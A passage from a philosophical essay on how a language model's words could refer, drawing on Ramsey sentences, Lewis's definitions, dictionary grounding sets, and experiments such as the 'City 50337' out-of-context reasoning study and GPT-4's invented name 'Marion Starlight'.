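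If every word keeps its ordinary meaning, there are no terms for variables to replace, so the Ramsey sentence of a theory is just the theory. This doesn't refute the view, but it may mean that human text gives a model more than observation terms give a Ramsey sentence, and that Ramsey's device is useful only for the parts of a model that are not human words.

But the view also leaves out a difference between "electron" and "wet". If Lewis is right, physicists fixed what "electron" refers to by describing a role in words they already had. If nothing had played that role, "electron" would have referred to nothing, like "phlogiston". Somebody who learns "wet" by getting wet doesn't depend on other words in this way. A model learns both words from the same text, but for the people who wrote that text, "electron" depended on many other words.

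### If only observation words are anchors

One could instead follow Carnap and let only words like "wet" and "red" keep their meanings. "Electron" and "phlogiston" then become variables. Phlogiston theory says that metals give something off when they burn, but they gain weight, so some of its defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Suppose that enough such repairs had made the theory fit every observation. By Ketland's theorem, its Ramsey sentence would then be true as long as there were enough unobservable things, so we couldn't use the truth of Ramsey sentences to tell "phlogiston" from "electron".

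"Sherlock Holmes" becomes a variable too, and the stories become the claim that somebody did all the things that Holmes does in them. If a man Doyle had never heard of happened to have done them, the claim would be true of him, but Kripke pointed out that Doyle would still not have been writing about that man.

Someone also has to identify the observation words, because a model's training treats "wet" and "electron" alike. Psychologists have collected ratings of how strongly people experience what a word stands for through sight, touch and the other senses. But the ratings fall on a scale, so using them to separate observation words from other words requires choosing a cutoff.

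Could a model draw the line itself? In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models the psychologists' questions about roughly 4,400 words. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. Some questions were about qualities such as how exciting a flower is or how easy it is to picture. Others were about how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

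Xu and colleagues then tested whether each of four models' answers differed from people's answers more than people's answers differed from each other. On the seven scales that didn't mention particular senses or movements, they found no evidence of a larger difference in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the six sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the five movement scales. GPT-4 did best, with no evidence of a larger difference on all seven of the first group, four of the sensory scales and two of the movement scales. So these models were least like people on the sensory and movement scales, which are the ones that would identify observation words.

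Newer models probably do better. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on fourteen scales, including colour, taste and smell, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, while two groups of people would reach about 0.89. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's. A current model could therefore draw a rough line, though it would be reproducing one that people had drawn.

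The same models did much worse when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to list what came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". People given the word "art" might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and other inner states. No model's correlation with people in how often each word drew each kind of response exceeded 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Yet the models had some of the missing information. Google's Gemma models have internal features that track categories such as "sensorimotor" and "social", and strengthening these features made the models list more properties of that kind.

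These results are about what people and models associate with a word, and don't by themselves show that the word means something different for the models. A judge may think of statutes when she hears "justice" and a prisoner may think of his cell, but they can still mean the same thing by the word when they disagree about whether a sentence was just.

### Meaning red without seeing it

People who have been blind from birth show more directly that referring to a colour is different from knowing what it looks like. Xu and colleagues mention studies in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely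 to match in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations.

Suppose a dealer sells a blind woman a blue car and tells her it is red. When she tells a friend that her car is red, she says something false. Her word "red" applies to red things and not to blue ones, although she has never seen either and could not sort them. "Red" is therefore an old term for her but not an observation term.

A text-only model inherits every word in the same way, from the people who wrote the text. Even "wet" can be an observation term only for those people. Anyone who wants to keep only the observation words as anchors must then explain why the model should inherit those words from its writers but not the others they understood equally well.

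The comparison with blind speakers is limited because a blind woman can feel and hear, means to use "red" as sighted people do, and can ask one of them what color her car is. Her case shows that someone who can't see can use "red" to refer to the color, but it doesn't show that a system with no senses can refer to anything.

Observation words are also in tension with the theory of inherited reference, which works best for names and for kind words such as "gold". Koch extends it only to other paradigm terms. Baggio and Murphy call the words it suits "an important but narrow class" and count adjectives among the difficult cases. If John and James are hunting each other, they argue, we might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so they doubt that such words pick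 out features of events in the world. One can reply that there are two chases, and that only James's is skilful.

They also ask a better question, which is where the history of a word like "athletic" could end. "Red" and "wet" are adjectives too, and the history of "red" leads to tomatoes, bricks and sunsets, which are not all made of the same stuff, as samples of gold are. Roughly, they share a look that people recognize, so human eyesight mostly has to settle what else counts as red.

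A model's "red" can still inherit its reference, but that depends on people having continued to sort things by how they looked, as well as on a sample that somebody once pointed to. So the words Carnap treated as most secure are harder for the theory of inheritance to explain than "electron", which he would have replaced with a variable. Lewis's old terms include both sorts of word, so they avoid the conflict.

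### If the anchors are reports

The anchors might also be sentences. The philosopher W. V. Quine called a sentence an *observation sentence* if, roughly, all competent speakers in the same situation would agree on whether it was true. "It's raining" is an example. Quine thought people first learn to connect such sentences as wholes with situations, and only later work out what the separate words contribute.

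On this view, whether "wet" is anchored depends on how it is used. It is anchored when somebody looking at the floor says "The floor is wet", but not in "Wet markets need better regulation". This seems closer to how people test their beliefs against the world, because they observe that something is wet, not "wet" by itself.

But anchoring a sentence to a situation doesn't settle what its words refer to. In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears people say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She naturally translates it as "Rabbit", but every occasion would fit "Undetached rabbit parts" just as well.

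Eighteenth-century chemists watching a candle might all have agreed that it was giving off phlogiston. If those chemists are the competent speakers, their sentence passes Quine's test. It was reliably connected with burning candles, but "phlogiston" named nothing. Similarly, trained physicists who see a certain trail in a cloud chamber may all agree that an electron has passed. Both sentences have the same sort of connection to what the speakers see, so that connection can't explain why "electron" refers and "phlogiston" doesn't.

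"Sherlock Holmes lit his pipe" reads like a report of something observed, but Arthur Conan Doyle made it up. Training text doesn't reliably mark which sentences are reports, nor does it mark which words are observational. The same sentence about rain may appear in a weather log and a novel.

Writing also separates a sentence from the situation it describes. "It's raining" is true on some days and false on others, and people who are there know which day the speaker means. Once the sentence is in a corpus, perhaps without its date, a model has only a record of someone else's judgment. So the view is probably right about where people's language connects to the world, but it needs to explain how individual words get their reference, and that explanation would also apply to words that never occur in reports.

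### How many words a dictionary needs

Whichever view is right, people can't have learned every word from other words. Stevan Harnad and his colleagues in Montreal have used dictionaries to estimate how many words people must have learned in some other way. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) treat a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word being defined.

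A dictionary of five words shows the idea.

| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| wet | water |
| water | wet, rain |
| rain | water, cloud |
| cloud | rain |
| umbrella | rain, wet |

Somebody who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from the definitions, because each definition uses another word she doesn't know. If she already knows "water" and "rain", she can look up "wet" and "cloud", and then "umbrella". Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call a set of words from which she can learn all the rest a *grounding set*. No single word is enough. If she knows only "water", for instance, she can't learn "rain" without "cloud" or "cloud" without "rain". The smallest grounding sets have two words, and there are three: "water" and "rain", "water" and "cloud", and "wet" and "rain".

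*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves the general rule that a grounding set must include at least one word from every loop of definitions. A reader who knows no word in a loop can't learn any of them from their definitions, since each depends on the one before. If she knows a word in every loop, some unknown word must have a definition she fully understands. She can learn that word and repeat the process until she knows every word.

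Finding the smallest grounding set of a real dictionary is hard, and no known method does it quickly in every case. Researchers can make the problem smaller by removing every word that defines nothing, such as "umbrella", and repeating this until no such words are left. What remains is the dictionary's *kernel*. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues obtained these figures for four English dictionaries:

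| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each case the smallest set is about 1.3% to 1.5% of the words. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing found only sets close to the smallest possible. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with limited English, and their editors meant to define every word using a list of 2,000. They didn't fully keep to it, but by this count a few hundred would have been enough.

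The figures depend on some large simplifications. The researchers used only the first meaning listed for each word as a given part of speech. If a dictionary lists the animal first under "bat", a definition of "innings" that mentions a bat will appear to depend on the animal. They also left out all grammar and words such as "if" and "not", so a reader with 373 words would need to understand those too. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding*, tried to reduce the problem of multiple meanings by translating definitions into a notation that labels different senses separately. They lost many definitions in translation and gave no new sizes for the smallest sets.

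The evidence is mixed on whether the words in a grounding set are observation words. Kernel words are more common than other words, and people learn them earlier. Most of the kernel is a large group of words that all lead to one another through their definitions, and on average these are no more concrete than words outside the kernel. Smaller groups around it are more concrete, and every smallest grounding set draws on both. Goulet and colleagues simplified their networks further, and in the versions that used the new notation, the remaining words were learned earlier but were *more* abstract. Lexicographers write for adults, as *Language Writ Large* (2024) points out, and can rely on them to know many abstract words already.

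Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues believe that people must learn a starting set of words through the senses. The networks imply only that people must learn these words by some means other than definitions. A defender of inherited reference could accept the figures and say that the writers learned the words through their senses and that the model inherited their reference.

Lewis's method might need even fewer words because, as Butterfield and Gomes stress, it can define several terms at once. Suppose one number is twice another, and the other is three less than the first. Each description mentions an unknown number, but only 6 and 3 fit both. A reader who looks up one word at a time would get stuck in a loop like this. Some loops have no unique solution. If "good" means the opposite of "bad" and "bad" means the opposite of "good", both definitions still hold when the two words are swapped.

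### From definitions to associations

The dictionary figures don't show that a few hundred anchors would be enough for a language model. They assume that a reader who understands the words in a definition knows what the new word means. A model learns how likely words are to occur in various contexts, and most relations of that kind are much weaker than the relation between a word and its definition.

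Suppose someone knows what "bread", "knife" and "toast" refer to, and also knows that "butter" often occurs near them. She can't tell from this whether butter is a spread, a kind of plate or a meal, and even if she guesses that it is a spread, it could be jam. She could learn what it is from the definition "a fat made by churning cream", if she knew the words in it. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues draw this distinction between networks of association, which link words to each other, and networks of definition, which describe what the defined words stand for.

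The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because dictionary definitions are often loose. Their example, "round red fruit" for "apple", fits a cherry too. A model also learns from whole sentences, including those in dictionaries. Thousands of remarks about butter melting in a pan, going rancid or coming from cows may narrow down the word's meaning more than a short definition would. The number of anchors a model needs therefore depends on how tightly each word's relations to other words constrain its meaning, which counting loops in a dictionary can't measure.

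Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, came closer to measuring it. In their tests on grids and colour codes, models saw examples of some words and had to apply the rest. They compared four versions of GPT-2 with GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger than the largest of the four. Each grid contained 0s and a single 1, whose position showed the direction. A model might see examples of "north", "east" and "northeast" and then have to give the word for a grid whose 1 was at the bottom. The examples were only in the prompt, and the models' parameters didn't change.

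GPT-3's first answer was right 30% of the time for directions it had not seen examples of. Random guessing among the eight directions would be right 13% of the time, and the versions of GPT-2 did about that well. The right word was among GPT-3's three most likely answers 60% of the time. For colours, the prompt gave the names and screen codes of six basic colours and 57 others close to one of them, such as shades of red. GPT-3 then named colours from other regions correctly 23% of the time according to the paper's results table, though the text gives over 40%. The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

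A model might have seen colour codes and labelled grids in its training text, so Patel and Pavlick added a control that rotated every direction word by the same angle and the colours in a similar way. They compare the task to being lost in the woods, where if somebody points east and calls it north, you will take west for south. GPT-3 did almost as well as before, scoring 29% for directions and 21% for colours. When the researchers assigned the words to positions at random, which destroyed the relations between them, its scores fell to 8% and 11%.

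The rotated task also shows that the relations GPT-3 had learned from text didn't determine which way was north; only the examples did. The relations fitted the false directions about as well as the true ones. If GPT-3's words already inherited a reference to real directions and colours, this gave it little or no help in the task. That isn't evidence against inheritance, since the blind woman can't sort colours either, but it does show a difference between what a word refers to and what its user can do with it.

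GPT-3 is an old model, and its modest scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge a more lasting limitation in the design of the experiment, which is that they could test only domains that they could write down as text. Their examples therefore connected words with other symbols. The top of a grid is north because people draw maps that way, and the code (255, 0, 0) stands for red because engineers built screens that show red when they receive it.

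## Can a model fix a new term by its relations to old ones?

On Lewis's account, a new term can get its reference entirely from old words, provided that exactly one thing fits what the theory says with them. If a model's words inherit reference from human writers, a model might also be able to learn a name nobody had used before from statements about how the thing named is related to things with familiar names. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tried something very close to this in *Connecting the Dots*. They wanted to know whether a model can work out a dangerous fact from scattered hints when the fact itself has been deleted from the training text.

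### City 50337

The researchers replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model a little further on new examples. One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km, and another placed City 50337 north of Kinshasa. No example identified the city behind a code, but the model had a standing instruction explaining that the codes were a GPS company's names for real cities.

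Treutlein and colleagues compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't succeed just by noticing which cities were close. Five wordings each for distance and direction made 5,000 examples per hidden city, and comparisons among the hidden cities added 45 more. With five hidden cities, each model had 25,225 examples. The researchers trained ten models this way, with different codes and wordings. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to the distances, converted about half of them to miles, and rounded them to the nearest hundred.

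Treutlein and colleagues asked the models for distances to far-off cities that were not in the examples, and the answers were wrong by 283 km on average. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that often answered "Paris" regardless of the code would sometimes be right, so the researchers also measured how often the models gave each correct answer across questions about all the codes. With five cities, that baseline can't average more than 20%. The models could also use the identities they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked to choose a common food in City 50337 from five dishes from France and nearby countries, they gave the right option a probability of 57%. GPT-4 did better on all these tests and reduced the distance error to about 180 km.

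The models were much worse at distances under 2,000 km, including the distance from City 50337 to Paris, which is zero. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing numbers smaller than any in their training examples. GPT-3.5 also mistook a hidden Ankara for Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to other Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The main experiment used famous cities for this reason, so the 56% comes from favourable cases.

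Putting up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, without any training, gave results no better than the baseline. But the researchers didn't let the model reason step by step, and a current model allowed to do so might solve the problem with school geometry.

Both models are now old, and the evidence from a newer one is mixed. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the task with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained small additions to the model and left its own parameters unchanged. The model had almost no success with questions about the hidden city when every layer had an addition, but it had some success with Tokyo when only one of the middle layers did. The result seems to depend a good deal on the model and the training method.

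### Solving for the city

The training examples form a small theory with "City 50337" as its new term. To see what the old words contribute, we can reduce it to three exact distances. The Ramsey sentence then says that there is a city *x* such that

$$d(x,\text{Nairobi})=6{,}500,\quad d(x,\text{Beijing})=8{,}200,\quad d(x,\text{Mexico City})=9{,}200,$$

where *d* is distance in kilometres. Treat the Earth as a sphere of radius *R*, about 6,371 km, and represent each place by an arrow of length 1 from the centre. If a place *x* lies at a distance *d* from a known place *a*, then

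$$x\cdot a=\cos(d/R).$$

This is a linear equation in the three coordinates of *x*. One such equation puts *x* on a circle around Nairobi, and a second puts it on a circle around Beijing. The circles cross at two points, Paris and a spot in the Indian Ocean about 2,400 km west of Perth.

| Place | Km from Nairobi | Km from Beijing | Km from Mexico City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6,500 | 8,200 | 9,200 |
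| Point in the Indian Ocean | 6,500 | 8,200 | 18,500 |
| Lima | 12,600 | 16,600 | 4,200 |

The two points are mirror images across the great circle through Nairobi and Beijing, which cuts the globe in half. A third city on that circle wouldn't help, because it would be equally far from both points. Mexico City is well off the circle, so the third distance leaves only Paris. The word "city" would also have been enough to exclude the other point, which is in the ocean, and so would the word "north", since Paris is north of Nairobi and the other point is south.

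The real examples are less exact because the researchers added errors. One example puts City 50337 11,800 km from Santiago, but Paris is about 11,650 km from Santiago. No place on Earth fits every example exactly, so under a strict reading of Lewis's rule, "City 50337" would refer to nothing, like "phlogiston". The name can refer to Paris only because Lewis allows for near misses, and Paris comes closer to fitting all the examples than any distant city does.

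If the errors are independent, someone could still locate the hidden city to within about ten kilometres by averaging them over 500 known cities. Ankara and Istanbul are 350 km apart, so the examples contained enough information to distinguish them, but the model mistook Ankara for Istanbul. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this mistake to the models' strong bias towards famous cities.

The code need not have referred to Istanbul, because a listener can guess wrongly who the detective's X is without changing who X is. If we apply Lewis's rule to the training text, the code names Ankara and the model has a false belief about Ankara. If we apply it to everything the model is disposed to say, the result is less definite, because the distances it gives may fit one city and its other answers another.

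Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, which it uses for many tasks, and that fine-tuning pushes its state at the code name towards something that works in the same way. That would fit the trouble with small cities, for which a model may have no well-developed representation. But the vectors that training added were not close to the difference between the model's states for the familiar word and for the code name, as one might expect, and training again from a different random start produced different vectors. So researchers cannot simply look for the vector for "Tokyo" inside the model and check whether the code name has acquired it.

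If the hypothesis is right, the model in the experiment found a second name for something it could already name. Lewis's method can also define terms for things that have no name yet. Another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks comes closer to that. They fine-tuned models on inputs and outputs of arithmetic functions with random six-letter names, then asked for definitions. The models could correctly define most of the simple functions, and they did well even with one that adds 883, a function few people can ever have had reason to name.

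### When "distance" becomes a variable

So far the word "distance" has kept its ordinary meaning. Suppose we replace it with a variable too, but leave the names of the known cities alone. The sentence now says that there are a relation *D* and a city *x* such that

$$D(x,\text{Nairobi})=6{,}500,\quad D(x,\text{Beijing})=8{,}200,\quad D(x,\text{Mexico City})=9{,}200.$$

Lima satisfies this as well as Paris does. Let *D* be ordinary distance, except that we measure from Paris whenever the question is about Lima. Then the *D* between Lima and Nairobi is 6,500, and the other two equations are also true. *D* obeys most of the usual rules for distances, such as the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Its only oddity is that it puts Lima and Paris zero kilometres apart.

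Adding Lima's true distances to the theory would exclude Lima, because one pair of cities can't have two distances, but any village whose distances the text never mentions could take its place. No number of added distances between named cities would exclude such a village as long as "distance" remained a variable. Although the names Nairobi, Beijing and Mexico City kept their reference, they couldn't help us find City 50337 unless the relation word was an anchor too.

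Relation words matter in the same way for deciding which conclusions follow. Van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, gives an example while discussing Bernard Bolzano, a nineteenth-century philosopher who asked which words in an argument must keep their meaning for it to be valid. If John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Paul, then John is taller than Paul. The argument stays valid if we change the names, but not if we replace "taller than" with an arbitrary relation such as "the mother of". Van Benthem adds that keeping the "-er" of "taller" is enough, since the argument also works for "older" and "heavier". So valid inference requires less than reference does here, because someone who knew only that John was something-er than Mary, and Mary than Paul in the same respect, could draw the conclusion about John and Paul but couldn't pick John out of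 a crowd.

One could try to exclude the altered *D* by requiring the relation to be natural, since "distance, except that Lima counts as Paris" is plainly artificial. Newman's critics proposed the same requirement, and it has the same drawback here. Learners may still favour natural relations in practice. A person who saw many of these numbers next to the names of familiar cities would soon guess that they were distances, and a model might well guess the same. But the person would be recognising a relation she already understood.

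This is a problem for anyone who hopes to anchor a model by its proper names. The theory of inherited reference is strongest for names, but here names don't anchor the model without "distance", which is neither a name nor a word for a kind of stuff. A photocopied road atlas still gives distances, so a model can probably inherit the meaning of a relation word too. To explain how "distance" first got its meaning, we would have to look at the people who paced out fields and measured roads.

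### Known relations, unknown names

In the reverse case, every city has a code and only "distance" keeps its meaning. The text then amounts to a globe with unlabelled pins in it. Turning the globe or replacing the whole arrangement with its mirror image changes none of the distances between the pins, so if the pins could be anywhere, distance alone would not fix the position of any of them. Learning which city one pin stands for would still leave the globe free to turn about that city. Learning a second would leave only the arrangement and its mirror image, and learning a third, off the great circle through the first two, would decide between them.

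But every pin must be on a city, because the text identifies the codes as cities. Two codes 1,000 km apart could stand for thousands of pairs of cities. With several hundred codes, nearly every way of turning the globe would put some pins in the sea, and most likely only the true arrangement would put every pin on a city. So "distance" and "city" might be enough to fix all the names, even if none of them is anchored. This depends on the world as well as the text, because it would fail if the Earth's cities were arranged symmetrically.

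Several experiments have combined familiar relation words with new names. Qin and colleagues, for example, used prompts about families whose members had random three-letter names. They found that a model's vector for a person was roughly the sum of a part for the name and a part for the role. They could calculate the difference between two roles using one name, then apply it to other names to make the model treat two people as if they had swapped roles. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues separate the new names from the familiar relation words more cleanly. They train only the vectors for the new names, on statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then test the model on unseen statements such as *a* < *c*.

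A model can pass such a test without its new names referring to anything. Any three numbers in increasing order satisfy *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, so *a* could be 4 or 7, and *a* < *c* follows either way. Similarly, the prompts about invented families need not describe any real mother and daughter. These experiments show that models can attach new names to familiar relations, which City 50337 also required, but they can't show that a model has connected a name to the thing it refers to, because the names in them don't refer to anything.

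Models may also find it harder to use an unfamiliar meaning than an unfamiliar name. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models novel meanings defined only in the prompt. Openly available models struggled to use those meanings, even when their internal states encoded them, and the best commercial reasoning models were also unreliable on the study's task. A definition in old words can therefore specify what a new term means without enabling the model to use it reliably.

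### Beth's test

In logic, a theory's old words settle a new one if any two situations that contain the same things, make the theory true and agree on every old word also agree on the new word. The logician Evert Beth proved in the 1950s that the theory then implies an explicit definition of the new word in terms of the old ones. His theorem applies to first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over things but not over properties or relations.

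The three exact distances pass this test if the theory also includes the geometry of the globe and the assumption that no two cities occupy the same spot. The explicit definition is "the city 6,500 km from Nairobi, 8,200 km from Beijing and 9,200 km from Mexico City". The unlabelled globe fails the test if a pin can be anywhere, because turning the globe preserves every distance but moves the pins. The usual way to prove a failure is to find a change like this, which leaves all the old words as they were but alters the new one. Logicians call this Padoa's method, and van Benthem says that Beth came to his theorem by thinking about the method.

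Van Benthem says that the observable facts rarely fix a theoretical term in this sense, except where somebody has introduced the term as an abbreviation. The toy theory of glowing and repelling suggests why. The observable facts would fix "X" if we added that whatever repels has X, since the theory would then imply that X applies to exactly the things that repel. But then "X" would be another word for "repels". Scientists want their new terms to be more than abbreviations, so they leave partly open what those terms apply to.

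A model's knowledge is also uncertain. Even if the blurred distances locate City 50337 to within ten kilometres of the centre of Paris, the code could still refer to Montreuil, Saint-Denis or Boulogne-Billancourt. Under Beth's test, a theory that allows both Paris and Saint-Denis doesn't define the code, even if Paris is a thousand times more probable.

Treutlein and colleagues' coin task is a purer example. Each training example reported a single toss of a coin with a code name, and the models had to learn how biased the coins were. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% accuracy, takes at least 122 tosses. No finite number of tosses would give certainty, since either coin could produce any sequence of heads and tails. All the models preferred the answer 80%, but those trained on an 80% coin preferred it more strongly. From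 the strength of this preference, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had clearly learned something about the coins from training that included nothing like a definition.

The old words and the data don't uniquely determine even the arithmetical functions, although their examples contained no errors. The inputs ran from −99 to 98. A function that adds 14 to inputs up to 98 and gives zero after that would have produced the same training text as one that always adds 14. When a model writes "x + 14", it is choosing the simpler of two hypotheses that fit everything it has seen. People would choose the same one, probably for the same sort of reason.

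Van Benthem asks whether Beth's theorem has softer versions that would yield definitions with exceptions, or probable ones, but he leaves the question open. Until somebody finds such a version, Lewis's rule is the better standard for a model, because it requires only that one thing in the actual world fit the theory well enough.

### Marion Starlight

Treutlein and colleagues assigned the code "City 50337" to Paris, so one could say that it referred to Paris because they meant it to. When a model makes up a name, no person has assigned it to anything. Lederman and Mahowald's account of derivative meaning relies on copying words that people have used, and they regard names that models make up as the main threat to it.

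Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and then state some facts about them. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, and played a critical part in the Revolution. Starlight became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, no human writer had ever used that name for him, so the model had no earlier use to copy.

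In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names some of its parts and uses the names to describe the picture. They judged this to be well within the abilities of models in 2024. Unlike Robespierre, who appears in the training text under his own name, the parts of this picture are new, so nobody could have referred to them before the model drew it.

### Whose intention could it be?

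According to the usual theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald therefore look for a human who might supply that intention if the model has none of its own.

People's ratings of a model's answers might help connect the model with the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière give them an important part in doing so. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models trained without such ratings also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably do the naming tasks well enough.

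The intentions of the model's creators are another possible source of a new name's reference. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature nobody has ever thought about, and the display refers to that temperature because the maker intended every reading to stand for one. An AI company might similarly intend the names its model invents to refer. But suppose one team builds a model to calculate how probable sentences are, and another team builds exactly the same model as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald think it would be odd if only the second team's model could name Robespierre.

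Perhaps the user intends the new name to refer to whoever best fits the description. They reply by imagining a model that is fed random strings of words, one of which happens to match their own request for a new name. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although nobody had asked for anything. This reply is awkward for them because, on their own account, a sentence made by picking words at random means nothing as a whole. Without a meaningful request, nothing establishes that the name should belong to a real person, and the answer could just as well be the outline of a novel.

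The last candidate is the reader, which Cappelen and Dever find the most promising. They hold, roughly, that a text's meaning depends on what an interpreter could come to know from it. This explains why a sentence that the wind writes in the sand means nothing, because a reader can't learn anything from the wind. But suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but it still wouldn't be a word. The example seems right, though it may show only that readers' knowledge isn't enough by itself. Unlike the croak, a model's words are connected to earlier uses of those words.

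### Explaining a model by its beliefs

Lederman and Mahowald themselves suggest that the intention might be the model's. They appeal to *interpretationism*, which they trace to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use.

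It is useful to say that a friend buys coffee because she wants some, since we can then predict that she'll want less after three cups. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict anything, because we can only tell when an apple wants something by watching it fall. If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to write that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain this from the training data and billions of parameters, but it is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor. Interpretationists don't think that having beliefs requires consciousness or much intelligence, and many of them would say that fish have beliefs.

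If models have intentions, the problem goes away. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre because the model intended it to, just as it would if a person had made up the name. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, but they don't claim that this evidence is decisive.

City 50337 lets us check how well such explanations work. If a fine-tuned model believes that City 50337 is Paris, it should say that the city is in France, choose French food, and give the right distance to London. The first two predictions were fairly accurate, but the third was poor because the models were bad at all short distances. The belief therefore explains some of the behaviour, and the range of numbers in the training examples explains the exception. Lederman and Mahowald allow for such exceptions, since people have beliefs and still make slips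 of the tongue. But they also expected that research into models' inner workings would not produce rival explanations that were as easy to use. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, that fine-tuning pushes the state at a code name towards an existing concept, is about as easy to use as the belief and makes many of the same predictions.

Many philosophers reject interpretationism, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that a next-token predictor intends to refer to Robespierre. This raises the question of how much one can explain without assuming that the model has any intentions.

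### Naming by description alone

Lewis's rule seems to handle "Marion Starlight". The text says that a real person called Marion Starlight was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, was paranoid, and played a critical part in the Revolution, among other things. All the words except the name are old, and if they have inherited their reference from historians, we only have to look for the person who fits. Robespierre fits best. Saint-Just and Couthon fit in part, because they sat on the same Committee and were guillotined on the same day. The paranoia and the critical part in the Revolution favour Robespierre, but with one or two fewer facts there might have been a tie, and the name would then have referred to nobody.

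This is compatible with the case of Luke and Peano, because other people were already using the name "Peano" when Luke learned it. Kripke agreed that a description can fix a name's reference when the name is first introduced. One of his examples was "Neptune", which an astronomer used for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had seen that planet.

However, the astronomer intended to name something, and one could object that a description in a text doesn't name anybody until someone uses it to do so. For example, the words "I hereby name this ship" don't name a ship if a faulty machine prints them. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the view that new names don't refer, but they worry that it makes apparently meaningful text meaningless. One response is to replace "Marion Starlight" with "someone", which gives the text's Ramsey sentence, "Someone wrote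 the pamphlet, was involved in the Committee and died by execution." That sentence is meaningful if the old words are, and Robespierre's life makes it true, so the text would lose only a name.

When a speaker has the facts wrong, her description may fit someone other than the person she means. Suppose a history teacher sets her class the same puzzle with Robespierre in mind, but misremembers so much that her clues fit Saint-Just better. Most people would say that her invented name refers to Robespierre and that her clues are bad. Under Lewis's rule, applied to the clues alone, the name refers to Saint-Just. If a model wrote the clues, someone who doesn't want to speak of its intentions could look at what produced them. If altering the internal states that the model uses for "Robespierre" changed the whole story, and altering those for "Saint-Just" changed nothing, there would be a causal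 route from what people wrote about Robespierre to the new name. That would be a reason to say that the new name inherited its reference through the word "Robespierre".

No such route exists for the picture, so only the description can fix the reference. Suppose the model draws a face and writes that Zib is the round eye on the left of the picture above. "Round", "eye" and "left" are old words. "The picture above" depends on context, but the conversation contains the picture, much as a printed manual contains its figures. Exactly one thing fits the description, so Lewis's rule gives "Zib" a reference even though the eye has only just been drawn.

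The relation word is again needed. If the face is symmetrical and the model writes only that Zib is one eye and Zob is the other, swapping the names leaves everything it has written true, so neither name refers by Lewis's rule. A person who wrote the same sentence might have meant the left eye by "Zib" all along, and interpretationists could say the same of a model if its later behaviour supported it. For example, the model might redraw the face with the left eye shut and write that Zib has winked. But that sentence and the new picture would also supply the detail that Lewis's rule requires. If the model never treats the two eyes differently, its behaviour gives an interpretationist no reason to say which one it meant by "Zib".

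## What do a model's concepts stand for when no human word names them?

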